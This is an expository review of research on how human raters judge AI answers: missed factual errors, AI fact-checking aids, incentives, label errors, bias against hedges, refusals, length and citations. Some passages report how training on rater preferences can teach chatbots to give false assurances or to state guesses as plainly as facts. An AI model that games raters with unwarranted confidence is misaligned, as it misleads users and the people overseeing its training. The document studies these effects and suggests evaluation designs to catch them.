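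The raters, however, were more accurate than the AI fact-checker on the sentences where it was least confident. The AI judged each sentence 50 times, and the researchers measured its confidence as the share of runs that agreed. On the 280 sentences where that share was 62% or less, the raters' majority verdict was right 71.3% of the time and the AI's 60.5%. Using the raters' verdicts on these sentences and the AI's on the rest gave 89.3% accuracy overall, better than either alone.

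Jain and colleagues then tested nine kinds of AI help, each with its own group of about 70 raters, alongside a group without help. On the 280 difficult sentences, only showing raters the AI's search results and word-for-word quotations from web pages clearly raised accuracy, from 69.3% without help to 73.3%. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict brought no reliable gain, because it helped where the AI was right and did harm where it was wrong. The quotations raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI was right and did no detectable harm where it was wrong (64.0%, against 61.5% without help). With several raters per sentence and quotations to read, the combined system reached 91.3%.

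Both experiments therefore support giving raters evidence without the AI's conclusion. Both also tested showing the AI's case for each side, which prevented people from trusting a wrong verdict but removed most of the benefit of a right one. The advantage of evidence is modest but useful, at four points on the hardest sentences. Even with passages from Wikipedia, Si and colleagues' participants were close to guessing on the claims that ChatGPT got wrong, perhaps because those claims were harder for everyone.

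A sign that sources exist is no substitute for reading them. Warren and colleagues put icons for the sources beneath some of their chatbot answers, but participants saw only a screenshot and could not open them. No type of label or icon differed reliably from the others in how accurate it made the answer seem. Across the whole experiment, people rated correct answers only about 0.15 points higher for accuracy than wrong ones, on the five-point scale. Dividing that gap by the spread of the ratings gives an effect size, $d$, of 0.16. If the ratings follow a bell curve, the chance that a random person who saw a correct answer rates it above a random person who saw a wrong one is

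$$P = \Phi\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Here this comes to about 55%, when 50% would mean that people could not tell the two apart at all.

Warren and colleagues then told everyone whether the answer was right and asked again how much they trusted the chatbot. Before this, people had trusted the chatbot more after correct answers than after wrong ones, with an effect size of 0.08, or 52% by the same formula. Afterwards the effect size was 1.94, or 91%. The question reminded people whether the answer was right just before they gave their rating, which probably widened the gap. Even so, the change is hard to reconcile with the idea that people see errors and don't mind them, since most seem to mind a good deal once somebody points the error out.

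### Time and practice

Kabir and colleagues' programmers had the tools to check answers but little time to use them. They judged 56 pairs in 240 minutes, or just over four minutes for each question, its two answers and the rating form. They often missed errors when checking meant running code or reading long documentation. Xu and colleagues' experts reported spending 15 to 30 minutes on each question. This extra time, as well as their expertise, may help explain why they paid more attention to facts.

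Si and colleagues set no time limit and found almost no correlation between time spent and accuracy (0.099). Among people who saw only ChatGPT's explanation, the correlation was −0.54, so slower people tended to be less accurate. This does not show that working faster improves judgment, because people spend longer on what they find difficult, and weak readers may take longer and still judge less accurately. Spending more time on an explanation also gives people no new evidence. To measure the effect of time, a researcher would have to assign it, giving some raters two minutes and others ten for the same answers and sources.

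Jain and colleagues' later experiment suggests that raters can improve considerably. When they drew on the same pool again, after many raters had practised, individual accuracy without AI help had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The researchers credit practice, but slower work may account for part of the gain. The first group spent about 2.4 minutes on each rating, while the later groups averaged 4.6. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the later one includes raters with AI help, who had more to read. Part of the gain may also come from the departure of people who disliked the task or did it badly.

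After practice, the quotations from web pages also no longer improved raters' accuracy on the difficult sentences, and the AI's full output, with its verdict and confidence, made raters less accurate than they were alone. An assistant that helps newcomers in a developer's tests could therefore make the same people less accurate a few months later.

### A reason to check

Raters may also miss errors because they gain nothing by finding them. Warren and colleagues asked 1,000 American AI users whether they check what chatbots tell them, and about 95% said they did so some of the time. The most common reasons were to be sure of the facts for themselves (59%) or before passing them on (52%). Neither reason applies to paid raters, who will not act on the answers or repeat them to a friend.

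The best recent evidence on incentives comes from people taking advice from AI rather than rating answers, so it applies to raters only by analogy. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 participants. Everyone was asked the same six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers picked details that online text seldom mentions so that the AI model they used would almost always get them wrong. Only some participants could consult the model.

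In the first experiment, people who could consult the AI answered "I don't know" to 6% of the questions, compared with 36% for people without it. In a later experiment, people with the AI gave far fewer correct answers than people without it, but they were more confident, rating their confidence at 76 out of 100 on average, compared with 30.

In three of the experiments, some participants gained ten cents for a correct answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one, and got nothing for declining to answer. With these stakes, people who could choose whether to consult the AI did so less often, for example on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3. Their share of correct answers rose by five to seven percentage points, to 16% or 17%. When the AI's advice appeared automatically, the stakes still raised the share from 7% to 14%, so some people must have overruled it. Among people without the AI, the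 stakes raised accuracy in only one of the three experiments.

Money therefore made people more sceptical of AI advice, but not nearly sceptical enough. In the fourth of the five experiments, where a reminder of the stakes accompanied every question, participants with the AI answered 16% of the questions correctly and declined 8%, which leaves 76% wrong. On average they lost

$$0.76 \times 10 - 0.16 \times 10 = 6 \text{ cents}$$

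on every question, when they could have declined all six and lost nothing. With the AI absent and the same stakes, people declined 41% and lost about half a cent.

Someone rating an answer also has a complete, confident reply on the screen and may be just as slow to admit not knowing. The comparison is limited because the advice in the study was almost always wrong, unlike the answers raters see. The questions were also hard to look up, so extra effort could do little to help participants, and Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether anyone searched elsewhere. Pay would probably help more where raters can find the answer by trying harder.

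### When the reference label is wrong

All these studies compare people's verdicts with reference labels, which can also be wrong. In *TheoPhysEval* (2026), Chandra and colleagues tested a model on research calculations in theoretical physics and reported that several answers first marked wrong turned out to be right. Under the original labels, a rater who accepted those answers would have been counted as fooled.

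Outside physics, it is often hard to agree on what counts as an error. Two researchers on Kabir and colleagues' team labelled the ChatGPT answers sentence by sentence, and on an early batch of 20 their agreement was only 0.45, on a scale like the one for Xu and colleagues' experts. They merged some categories, sharpened the definitions of others and eventually reached 0.83. Jain and colleagues' labels came from other human raters, chosen for quality, so their 87.7% for the AI fact-checker is strictly its rate of agreement with those raters. Jain's team and Si's both sorted the AI's output by its final verdict alone, so a "correct" explanation in the table above may contain false statements that happen to lead to the right conclusion.

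Mistakes in the labels matter more as models improve. Let $p$ be the share of answers that are truly wrong, $d$ the share of those that raters catch, and $e$ the share of correct answers that the labels wrongly call errors. If raters, rightly, accept all of the mislabelled answers, the detection rate they appear to have is

$$\frac{dp}{p + e(1-p)}$$

Suppose raters catch 60% of real errors and the labels wrongly mark 2% of correct answers as errors. If 10% of answers are wrong, the raters appear to catch 51% of errors. If a better model gets only 2% of answers wrong, they appear to catch only 30%, though their skill hasn't changed. In the second case, about 70% of the errors they appear to miss are correct answers with the wrong label.

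Labels can also make raters look more accurate than they are. If the people who write the labels miss the same smooth, confident falsehoods as the raters, those misses aren't counted. A sensible check is to have someone use sources to re-examine the cases where raters and labels disagree, without knowing which judgment came from the rater and which from the label. That person should also check a sample of cases where the two agree, because that is where any shared mistakes would be.

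### A rating task in which errors count

To help raters catch the false claim in the first bread answer, that refrigeration halts staling, a developer could show them that sentence separately, with quotations from a few good sources on starch and temperature, and leave out any AI verdict. Jain and colleagues had their raters judge one sentence at a time, partly because reliable labels are easier to collect that way. At four minutes a sentence, a ten-sentence answer takes 40 minutes, which few developers will pay for across thousands of comparisons. The AI fact-checker could reduce this cost, since Jain and colleagues needed human verdicts on only 280 of their 1,918 sentences, about 15%. That works only as long as the AI's confidence reliably predicts its errors, so the developer would have to keep having people check some of the sentences the AI is sure about.

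The form should first ask whether the claims are correct, then ask separately which answer is better. In Hosking and colleagues' study, raters' overall scores followed their error marks more closely when they completed the error checklist first. Xu and colleagues likewise recommend scoring factuality, completeness and ease of understanding separately instead of asking for one overall preference. With separate scores, a developer can identify and discard answers that raters liked but found to be false, which a single score would not allow.

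Raters also need to be able to say that they can't tell, and a reason to say it when it is true. Suppose a correct verdict earns $r$, a wrong one costs $c$, and "can't tell" earns nothing. A rater who thinks a verdict has probability $q$ of being right gains by giving it only if

$$qr > (1-q)c, \quad \text{that is,} \quad q > \frac{c}{r+c}$$

Marcoccia and colleagues set equal stakes, which put this threshold at 50%. To get verdicts only from raters who are at least 80% sure, a developer would need to deduct four times as much for a wrong verdict as a right one earns. This works only if raters know how sure they ought to be, and people who had just read AI advice clearly did not. Feedback on some of their verdicts might teach raters to judge their own certainty better.

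Paying for accuracy and giving feedback both require answers whose correctness the developer already knows. Mixing such answers into the ordinary work, some with planted errors and some without, supplies them. It also gives a running estimate of what raters miss. Suppose they flag a share $s$ of the planted errors, a share $a$ of the answers known to be correct, and a share $f$ of the ordinary answers. If the planted errors are as hard to spot as the natural ones, the true share of wrong answers, $p$, follows from

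$$f = sp + a(1-p), \quad \text{so} \quad p = \frac{f-a}{s-a}$$

If raters flag 60% of planted errors, 5% of known correct answers and 16% of ordinary answers, then 20% of the ordinary answers are probably wrong. With 50 planted errors, the 60% figure would have a standard error of about seven percentage points, and 200 would halve that. The estimate's weak point is its assumption that planted errors are as hard to notice as natural ones. If they are cruder, raters will seem better at finding errors than they are. Hosking and colleagues' distractors, which were answers to a different question, showed that raters were paying attention, but could not show whether they would notice a wrong date.

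People discover some errors only when they act on the answer. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) had 200 people shop for products with the help of one of two chatbots. Each shopper had a requirement, such as 8K resolution for a television, and had to ask the chatbot which products met it. Shoppers decided whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. Those who had bought something then learned whether it met the requirement, and everyone rated the service again.

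The researchers trained the first chatbot on verdicts given right after the conversation and the second on verdicts given after a simulated outcome. Another language model gave the verdicts in both cases. Human shoppers then gave the two chatbots almost the same first ratings, 3.74 and 3.69, so an immediate rating would have ranked the worse chatbot slightly ahead. After the shoppers learned what they had bought, the first chatbot's rating fell to 2.65, while the second's was almost unchanged at 3.71. The regret rate, based on whether buyers chose to return the product, was 64% with the first chatbot and 23% with the second.

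Liang and colleagues explain the difference by asking what each rating depends on. Let $U(s)$ be the value to the user of a situation $s$, for instance one in which the new television does have 8K resolution. Straight after the conversation, a rater can only judge by expectation:

$$V_{\text{before}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b_z}[U(s)]$$

where $b_z$ is what the rater believes after reading the answer $z$. A false assurance changes $b_z$ and so raises the rating. Once the outcome is known, the rater judges by

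$$V_{\text{after}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P}[U(s)]$$

where $P$ describes how things really stand, or a simulation that does not depend on what the chatbot said. No wording can give a television more pixels.

Waiting for outcomes before rating answers works better for shopping than for many other requests. The result of medical or financial advice may take years to appear, and sound advice sometimes turns out badly through bad luck. A good outcome can also hide a false statement. Suppose an answer recommends freezing a loaf and falsely explains that the cold kills the bacteria that make bread stale. Someone who follows the advice will find the bread soft a week later and rate the answer highly. Only a separate question about the explanation would reveal the mistake.

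## Whether raters reward confidence or punish doubt

In Hosking and colleagues' experiment, answers written to sound authoritative got higher quality scores than answers written to sound unsure. Raters may have rewarded boosters such as "definitely", or they may have marked down hedges such as "perhaps". Either habit would put the assertive answer ahead. To tell them apart, a researcher needs a third version of the same claim with neither kind of word:

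- Hedged: "I'm not sure, but the fridge may make bread go stale faster."
- Plain: "The fridge makes bread go stale faster."
- Boosted: "The fridge definitely makes bread go stale faster."

| If raters ... | Plain against boosted | Plain against hedged | Boosted against hedged |
|---|---|---|---|
| only reward boosters | Boosted wins | Even | Boosted wins |
| only punish hedges | Even | Plain wins | Boosted wins |
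| do both | Boosted wins | Plain wins | Boosted wins by more |
| dislike any remark about certainty | Plain wins | Plain wins | Even |

Comparing boosted with hedged answers gives the same result in each of the first three rows, so only the plain version can distinguish those rows. Hosking and colleagues' baseline cannot serve as that version because its answers also differed in content.

The distinction matters to anyone who trains a model on the scores. If raters love boosters, the model would learn to write "definitely" everywhere, which is easy to notice. A dislike of hedges would instead teach it to state its guesses in the same plain words as its facts, and a reader wouldn't notice anything odd.

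### Hedges and boosters in preference data

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, looked for both kinds of wording in four preference datasets that had served to train a publicly available reward model. They expected to find more boosters in the texts that raters had chosen, and found slightly fewer:

| | Chosen texts | Rejected texts | Chosen ÷ rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
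| Contain a booster | 2.72% | 2.95% | 0.92 |
| Contain a hedge | 4.47% | 5.02% | 0.89 |

Zhou and colleagues also compared plain, boosted and hedged texts in pairs. Raters chose plain texts 9% more often than boosted ones. They chose hedged texts 8% less often than boosted ones and 9% less often than plain ones. The researchers conclude that raters are biased against uncertainty but not towards certainty.

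The first half of that conclusion is well supported, since boosters lost ground on both measures. The second half is shakier. Plain texts beat boosted and hedged ones by about the same margin, as they would if raters disliked any remark about certainty. Only the direct comparison of boosted with hedged texts singles out hedges. The three margins also don't fit on one scale. Under the Bradley–Terry model odds multiply, so plain texts should beat hedged ones by

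$$1.09 \times \frac{1}{0.92} \approx 1.18$$

which means that raters would choose hedged texts about 16% less often than plain ones, when the reported figure is 9%. The likeliest reason is that each comparison draws on different texts about different questions, and these differ in much more than a "perhaps". One of the four datasets is also called "Synthetic Instruct GPT Pairwise", so some of the choices may not have come from people at all.

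The reward model trained on these datasets gave a clearer order. Zhou and colleagues used it to score 183 short replies to questions such as "What is the capital of Mauritania?", with 30 common openings like "I think it's". Plain replies averaged 4.03, boosted ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86, so the model penalised boosters heavily and hedges even more. If gaps between its scores give odds, as in InstructGPT's reward model, these averages imply that people would choose a boosted reply over a hedged one about 15 times as often as the reverse. No preference in the human choices was nearly that strong. Short replies about capital cities are unlike most of the model's training texts, so the order of the scores is probably more trustworthy than their size.

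That order may explain another result in the same paper. Among the GPT-3 models, the original version and the one trained only on example answers used more hedges than boosters, while the version trained with RLHF used more boosters than hedges. Even if raters don't reward boosters, penalizing hedges more heavily would make training remove hedges faster, leaving more boosters than hedges. Such training would favor plain statements most. When Zhou and colleagues gave nine chat models multiple-choice questions without asking about certainty, only 5% of the answers contained any hedge or booster.

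### Confidence and admitted limits in arena votes

Newer data from Arena seem at first to contradict this. Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, took 10,000 English conversations from the summer of 2024 and had an AI model label which of the two answers showed a given trait more, for example which one "makes more confident statements". They then compared the labels with the votes. Their measure, called strength, works out as

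$$\text{strength} = r\,(2a - 1)$$

where $r$ is the share of pairs in which one answer shows the trait more, and $a$ is the share of those pairs in which the voter preferred that answer. Zero means that the trait tells us nothing about the vote. Confident statements had a strength of +0.10, close to the +0.11 for factual correctness (as the AI model judged it). Acknowledging limits or uncertainty had a strength of −0.05, the same as refusing to answer.

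The trait labels are relative. If one answer says "the fridge makes bread go stale faster" and the other says it "may", the first is labelled more confident, although it contains no booster. A voter who merely disliked hedges would therefore produce a positive strength for confidence, so this result doesn't establish that voters reward confidence twice as much as they punish doubt.

The factor $r$ causes a further problem, because a trait that rarely appears cannot have a large strength. Suppose one answer is more confident than the other in 80% of pairs, but one admits more limits than the other in only 20%. The reported strengths would then mean that the more confident answer wins 56% of the time and the one that admits more limits wins 37.5%. Admitting more limits would lower an answer's chance of winning by twice as much as sounding more confident would raise it. The strengths are compatible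 with either hypothesis, and Findeis and colleagues say that the strengths measure correlation and cannot establish a cause.

Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026), in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, found a result that seems to conflict with the idea that raters reward confidence. They used an algorithm to find recurring differences between the answers in 27,734 pairs, then estimated how each difference affected the choices of people and of three AI judges. One difference was whether an answer focused on concrete structures and measurable processes "rather than flexibility or embracing uncertainty". The AI judges favoured the concrete answers, while people leaned towards those that emphasised flexibility or uncertainty.

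This is weaker evidence about hedging than it sounds. The researchers had removed questions with an objectively correct answer, so the uncertainty here is more like that of someone wondering whether to change careers. Advice to accept that kind of uncertainty can be worded without a single "perhaps". The description also combines several ideas, and people may have liked the flexibility. Answers in the same data also differed in whether they took a personal stance without disclaimers about being an AI. Only Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, among all the judges, leaned towards answers with the disclaimers.

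AI judges are a poor substitute for people here because they disagree with one another about hedges. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that in a dataset of answers about images, scored by OpenAI's GPT-4V, the preferred answers contained 1.48 times as many hedges as rejected answers of similar length. *Style over Substance?* (2026) reports that AI reviewers of scientific papers consistently gave lower scores when a paper contained more hedges, while extra boosters did not reliably raise scores. In that second study, the researchers edited rewritten versions of the same papers, adding hedges to some and adding or removing boosters in others, while leaving the other kind of word largely alone. Testing human raters with the same edits would show whether they reward confidence or punish doubt.

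### False answers and refusals

A refusal expresses more doubt than any hedge, and people strongly dislike it. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, showed 599 Americans 18 questions each on subjects such as health, law and finance. The AI gave true and false answers and, in four of the five groups, some refusals. After each reply, participants rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and estimated how confident the AI was. They also rated the accuracy of the true and false answers.

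True answers scored highest on every measure. People rated them about 0.8 points more accurate than false answers and were about 0.75 points more satisfied with them. They also thought the AI was more confident in its true answers, although nobody had told it to vary its tone. People preferred an answer they had some doubts about to no answer at all, and were about 1.6 points more satisfied with false answers than with refusals.

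However, a refusal also withholds the information that the person asked for, whereas "I'm not sure, but I think it's Nouakchott" supplies it. One comparison helps to separate dislike of doubt from dislike of getting no answer. When only two of the 18 replies were refusals, adding a reason, such as that the AI had found conflicting information, raised satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91 but did not reliably make the AI seem more confident. So at least part of the dislike was for being told nothing. With four refusals, the same explanations made little difference.

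Ratings also depend on what people are asked to rate. Participants disliked the individual refusals, but at the end the five groups rated the system as a whole about the same. Most developers collect scores answer by answer, so they will record a penalty for refusing even though refusals may not lower users' opinion of the product.

### Liking, believing and acting

Someone may like an answer without believing it, or believe it and still look it up before acting. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) explains that researchers on automation distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a choice about what to do. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that set each claim in an AI's answer beside its evidence. The interface made the 26 participants trust the AI less, but how much they relied on it did not change significantly, though a study this small could easily have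 missed a change. A preference score measures liking and does not directly measure trust or reliance, but researchers often treat the three as the same.

Another experiment in Zhou and colleagues' paper gives the clearest three-way comparison of how people act on boosted, plain and hedged replies. The researchers showed 25 people the openings of an AI's replies to questions about obscure capital cities, without the answers, and asked whether they would rely on the reply or look it up. People relied on the reply nearly 90% of the time whether the opening was boosted or plain, but chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time when it was hedged. We would expect this pattern if people react only to hedges, but reliance on plain statements was already so close to the maximum that boosters had little room to increase it.

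In the second experiment of *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 179 people estimated the probability that an AI's answer was correct after reading that it was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure". Their estimates rose at each step, for three different models and two kinds of question. But "somewhat sure" is a mild hedge, and the study had no version that gave the answer without expressing either doubt or confidence. The higher estimates for "sure" could therefore come from removing doubt as much as from adding confidence. Park and colleagues' experiment on moral reasoning has a similar limitation, because its "neutral" texts included hedges such as "likely" and "suggests".

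The wording also changed the content of some explanations in the study by Steyvers and colleagues. When the AI was asked to sound unsure about a physics question it had answered correctly, it invented the doubt that two carts stuck together might be moving in different directions. A reader who then trusted the answer less was reacting to bad physics as well as to the hedge. The shortest versions, such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]", avoid this problem.

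Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, varied only the opening of an AI's answers and measured all three reactions. Their 404 participants answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and could use any source they liked. Most also saw the AI's answers, four of them right and four wrong. In two groups, a random half of the answers opened with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems ...") or impersonally ("It's not clear, but it seems ...").

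| | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the AI's answers (1–5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 |
| Final answer agreed with the AI's | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% |
| Wish to use the AI (1–5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 |
| Final answer correct | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% |

People who saw first-person hedges believed the AI less, followed it less and wanted to use it less than people who saw no hedges, but they got more questions right. All four differences were statistically significant. A developer who ranked the two versions by how much people wanted to use them would have put the version without hedges first, even though its users got fewer questions right.

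The hedges were assigned to answers at random, so they carried no information. They helped because the AI was wrong half the time, so almost anything that made people more careful would have helped. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, the same hedges might well have lowered accuracy. People also seem to have been more careful with the answers that had no hedge. The first-person group was right on 75.7% of questions with a hedge and 73.6% of those without, compared with 63.9% in the group that saw no hedges.

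People who saw impersonal hedges agreed with 70.9% of the hedged answers and 84.7% of the unhedged ones, so the hedges clearly influenced them. Yet they wanted to use the AI as much as people who had seen no hedges, and significantly more than people who had seen first-person ones. People may be put off by an assistant that confesses ignorance rather than by the uncertainty itself. Kim and colleagues did not ask anyone to choose between two answers, so it remains to be tested whether impersonal hedges would also avoid a penalty in preference scores. They also did not test a boosted version.

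### When disliking a hedge is reasonable

Raters are right to penalize hedging when the assistant knows the answer. If an assistant knows that the capital of Vanuatu is Port Vila but says "I'm not certain, but maybe the capital of Vanuatu is Port Vila", its answer is worse than a plain statement because it leads people to check it unnecessarily.

Zhou and colleagues measured this effect in a 50-round game with feedback after each round. Players gained a point for relying on a correct answer, lost one for relying on a wrong answer, and got nothing for looking it up. When hedges always went with wrong answers and boosters with correct ones, players made the right decision 97% of the time. In another version, the AI hedged five correct answers during the first 20 rounds, and players made the right decision in only 66% of the affected rounds. When it instead boosted five wrong answers, the figure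 was 76%. Needless hedges therefore did more damage at first, but the damage from false certainty lasted longer. Once the AI's wording became reliable again, players who had met needless hedges recovered to 98%, while those who had met false certainty reached only 86%.

The system's misplaced hedges may have had a similar effect in *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration*. People's acceptance of correct contributions fell from 87% to 49% with these hedges, but the differences between the conditions were not statistically significant.

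Raters who can't check an answer also have a reason to distrust hedging. When Zhou and colleagues asked chat models to express their certainty, 53% of the confidently worded answers were correct, compared with 32% of the hedged ones and the 25% expected from guessing. A rater who knew nothing about the subject and always avoided the hedged answer would have picked the correct one more often than not. Some of the penalty for hedges in preference data could therefore be a penalty for being wrong. But people also hedge for reasons unrelated to what they know. Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, point out that people hedge to be polite, especially to someone of higher status, and to protect their credibility in case they turn out to be wrong.

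Whether a particular hedge is justified depends on two probabilities. Let $p$ be the chance that the model's claim is right, and $c$ the chance that a reader takes its wording to convey. If we measure the reader's error as the squared distance between $c$ and the outcome (1 if the claim is true, 0 if it is false), the expected error is

$$p(1-c)^2 + (1-p)c^2 = (c-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The last term doesn't depend on the wording, so the better wording is the one that conveys a probability closer to $p$. Suppose readers take a plain statement to mean 90% and "may" to mean 50%. Then "may" is better when $p$ is below 70%, and the plain statement is better above that. A rater who always prefers the plain statement is therefore right only when $p$ is above 70%.

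Reference labels alone can't sort these cases, because a lucky guess should be hedged even though it is correct. The data would also need an estimate of $p$ for each claim, made before anyone sees the outcome. Steyvers and colleagues took this estimate from the probabilities that the models internally assigned to their answers. A randomly chosen correct answer had a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one about 75% to 78% of the time, where 50% is chance. When people made their own estimates after reading the models' ordinary explanations, the figure was only 59% to 60%. People's estimates were noticeably better when the researchers kept only the judgments in which the wording happened to match the model's confidence. The researchers did not ask people which wording they liked.

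The value of $c$ has to come from readers, and it varies a good deal. According to Ulmer and colleagues, people use and interpret "possible" for probabilities anywhere from 17% to 89%. In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) asked ten native speakers of each of seven languages what range of confidence various phrases conveyed. Italian and Hindi speakers read more confidence into the weakest phrases than speakers of the other languages did, and Japanese speakers read less into the strongest. The same degree of hedging could therefore mislead some readers even if it informs others.

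Once $p$ and $c$ are known, a researcher could show raters the same claim in hedged, plain and boosted versions, assigned at random, and see whether the penalty for hedging shrinks as $p$ falls. Ordinary raters might fail this test without being biased, because they can't see $p$ and may have learned that hedged answers tend to be worse. So a second group should rate the same answers after learning which claims are false. If these raters still prefer the false claim "the fridge keeps bread soft" to "the fridge may keep bread soft", they are punishing the doubt itself, since they know it was warranted.

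## Fluent writing, length and formatting

A hedge changes how strongly an answer commits to a claim, but fluent sentences, bold type and extra words can raise an answer's score without changing its claims or how strongly it commits to them. The correct bread answer, for example, recommends freezing whatever the asker won't eat in a day or two. If the writer misspells "freeze", a rater who knows nothing about starch can still see the mistake and may suspect that the writer was careless about the facts too. If the writer puts "freeze" in bold, the rater finds the recommendation at once and may give the answer credit for clarity. A heading and a few bullet points can suggest that the writer understands the subject well, even if the bullet points are wrong.

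Length is harder to judge. "Bread is a staple in many homes, and keeping it fresh is a common worry" adds fifteen words and no advice. "Slice the loaf before freezing, so that you can take out only what you need" also adds fifteen words, and most people would be glad of them. An answer's length $L$ is the number of points it makes, $n$, multiplied by the average number of words per point, $w$:

$$L = n \times w$$

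Only $w$ is a matter of presentation, because changing $n$, the number of claims, changes what the answer says. A rater who prefers longer answers may be rewarding either. An answer with more claims is also more likely to contain an error. If each claim independently has a 2% chance of being false, the chance of at least one error is about 10% with five claims and 26% with fifteen.

### Planted errors, imitation and citations

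In *Style Over Substance* (2023), Wu and Aji deliberately included flawed answers to 40 general questions, such as how to deal with stress. They had GPT-4 write twelve versions of each answer, then checked and edited them by hand. Half the versions were about 100 words long and half were about 50. Some were correct, some had minor errors (invented names or wrong numbers), and some had major errors (bad advice, such as drinking ten cups of coffee a day to relieve stress). Others were factually correct but had the spelling or grammar mistakes of someone learning English.

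The 377 crowd raters and 20 people with master's degrees compared the versions in pairs. Wu and Aji call the second group experts, though its members were not chosen for their knowledge of the subjects. The ratings use the Elo scale from chess, with every version starting at 1,000.

| Version of the answer | Crowd raters | Raters with a master's degree |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, 100 words | 1091 | 1162 |
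| Correct, 50 words | 970 | 1029 |
| One minor factual error, 100 words | 1074 | 1137 |
| About three major factual errors, 100 words | 1025 | 892 |
| Spelling mistakes, 100 words | 1041 | 1138 |
| Grammar mistakes, 100 words | 1015 | 1108 |

Among crowd raters, three major errors lowered an answer's rating by 66 points, while halving its length lowered it by 121. At those ratings, the long answer with three major errors would score about 58% against the short correct one, counting a tie as half a win. Grammar mistakes lowered ratings about as much as major errors did, and the ten-point difference could be due to chance, even with some 880 comparisons for each version.

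The raters with master's degrees took major errors much more seriously, deducting 270 points for them and 133 for halving the length. These figures are rough because each version appeared in only about 33 of their comparisons, and chance could easily move a rating by 50 points.

Wu and Aji then asked raters to judge accuracy, helpfulness and language separately. On accuracy alone, crowd raters still gave short correct answers 963 points and short answers with major errors 955. Asking about correctness separately is therefore not enough if raters don't check the answers. The raters were also lenient about language, scoring correct English only 45 points above English with grammar mistakes when they judged language alone. Many were probably skimming, since the form let them vote after 20 seconds.

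The experiment controls errors better than it controls length. A 50-word answer about stress has room for fewer remedies than a 100-word one, so part of the 121 points may be a fair deduction for leaving things out.

A model can also copy another model's style without acquiring its knowledge. For *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained open models on up to 150 million tokens of text, much of it ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online. About 70 crowd raters then compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 requests, without knowing which was which. They judged about 70% of the best imitation model's answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better.

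The imitation had learned ChatGPT's style. Before training, the model used a list in 13% of the cases where ChatGPT did, and afterwards in 81%. GPT-4 classed 57% of its answers as authoritative in tone before training and 98% after. But on Natural Questions, a test of factual questions that people had typed into Google, the larger model's score fell from 20 to 15, while ChatGPT scored 31. When asked how one machine-learning method improves on another, ChatGPT and the imitation both gave an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but ChatGPT's answer was mostly correct and the imitation's was wrong throughout.

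The raters did not see the answers to Natural Questions, so the study doesn't measure how many errors they missed. The test also required an exact match with the expected words, so a model could lose points for wordier answers even if its factual knowledge hadn't declined. A safer finding to rely on is that broad imitation of ChatGPT didn't improve scores on any of the three benchmarks the researchers tried. The high ratings also reflected a real improvement beyond fluent writing, since the original models often failed to follow instructions and the imitations stayed on task. Raters also gave higher marks to imitations built on larger models, which did have more factual knowledge.

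In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) checked whether AI search engines cite sources that support their answers. They put 1,450 queries to four engines. Trained crowd raters scored each answer from 1 to 5 for fluency and for how helpful it seemed, then compared its sentences with the cited pages.

| Search engine | Fluency | Seeming helpfulness | Sentences that their citations fully support | Citations that support their sentence |
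|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 4.40 | 4.34 | 58.7% | 89.5% |
| NeevaAI | 4.43 | 4.48 | 67.6% | 72.0% |
| Perplexity | 4.51 | 4.56 | 68.7% | 72.7% |
| YouChat | 4.59 | 4.62 | 11.1% | 63.6% |

YouChat wrote the most fluent and helpful-seeming answers and had the worst citations by both measures. Liu and colleagues report a correlation of −0.96 between seeming helpfulness and the share of citations that supported their sentence. This is a nearly perfect inverse correlation, but it matches the averages in the table, which are only four points. The other measure of support doesn't follow this pattern, since Perplexity ranked first on it and second on fluency.

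Bing Chat kept close to the wording of its sources, so the sources supported its text, but the text was sometimes beside the point. For a question about whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, it copied statements about biological evolution, which raters were right to find unhelpful. A sentence without a supporting citation may also be true, so the correlation does not mean that raters were fooled into liking bad citations. The study's firmer result is that citations fully supported only about half of the sentences in answers that averaged 4.5 out of 5 for both fluency and helpfulness. A reader who never opens the sources would not find this out.

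### How style control works

Arenas have large numbers of votes on answers that differ in every respect at once. LMSYS, the research group that ran Chatbot Arena, tried to separate the differences statistically in *Does style matter?* (2024). For every vote, it counted the tokens, headings, bold passages and lists in each of the two answers. It then expressed the difference in each count $f$ as a share of the total:

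$$d = \frac{f_A - f_B}{f_A + f_B}$$

Twenty extra tokens make a large difference to a 20-token answer ($d = 0.33$) and almost none to a 500-token one ($d = 0.02$). LMSYS put these differences on a common scale, so that one unit is one standard deviation, roughly the size of a typical difference between two answers. Calling the rescaled differences $z_k$, it added them to the Bradley–Terry formula:

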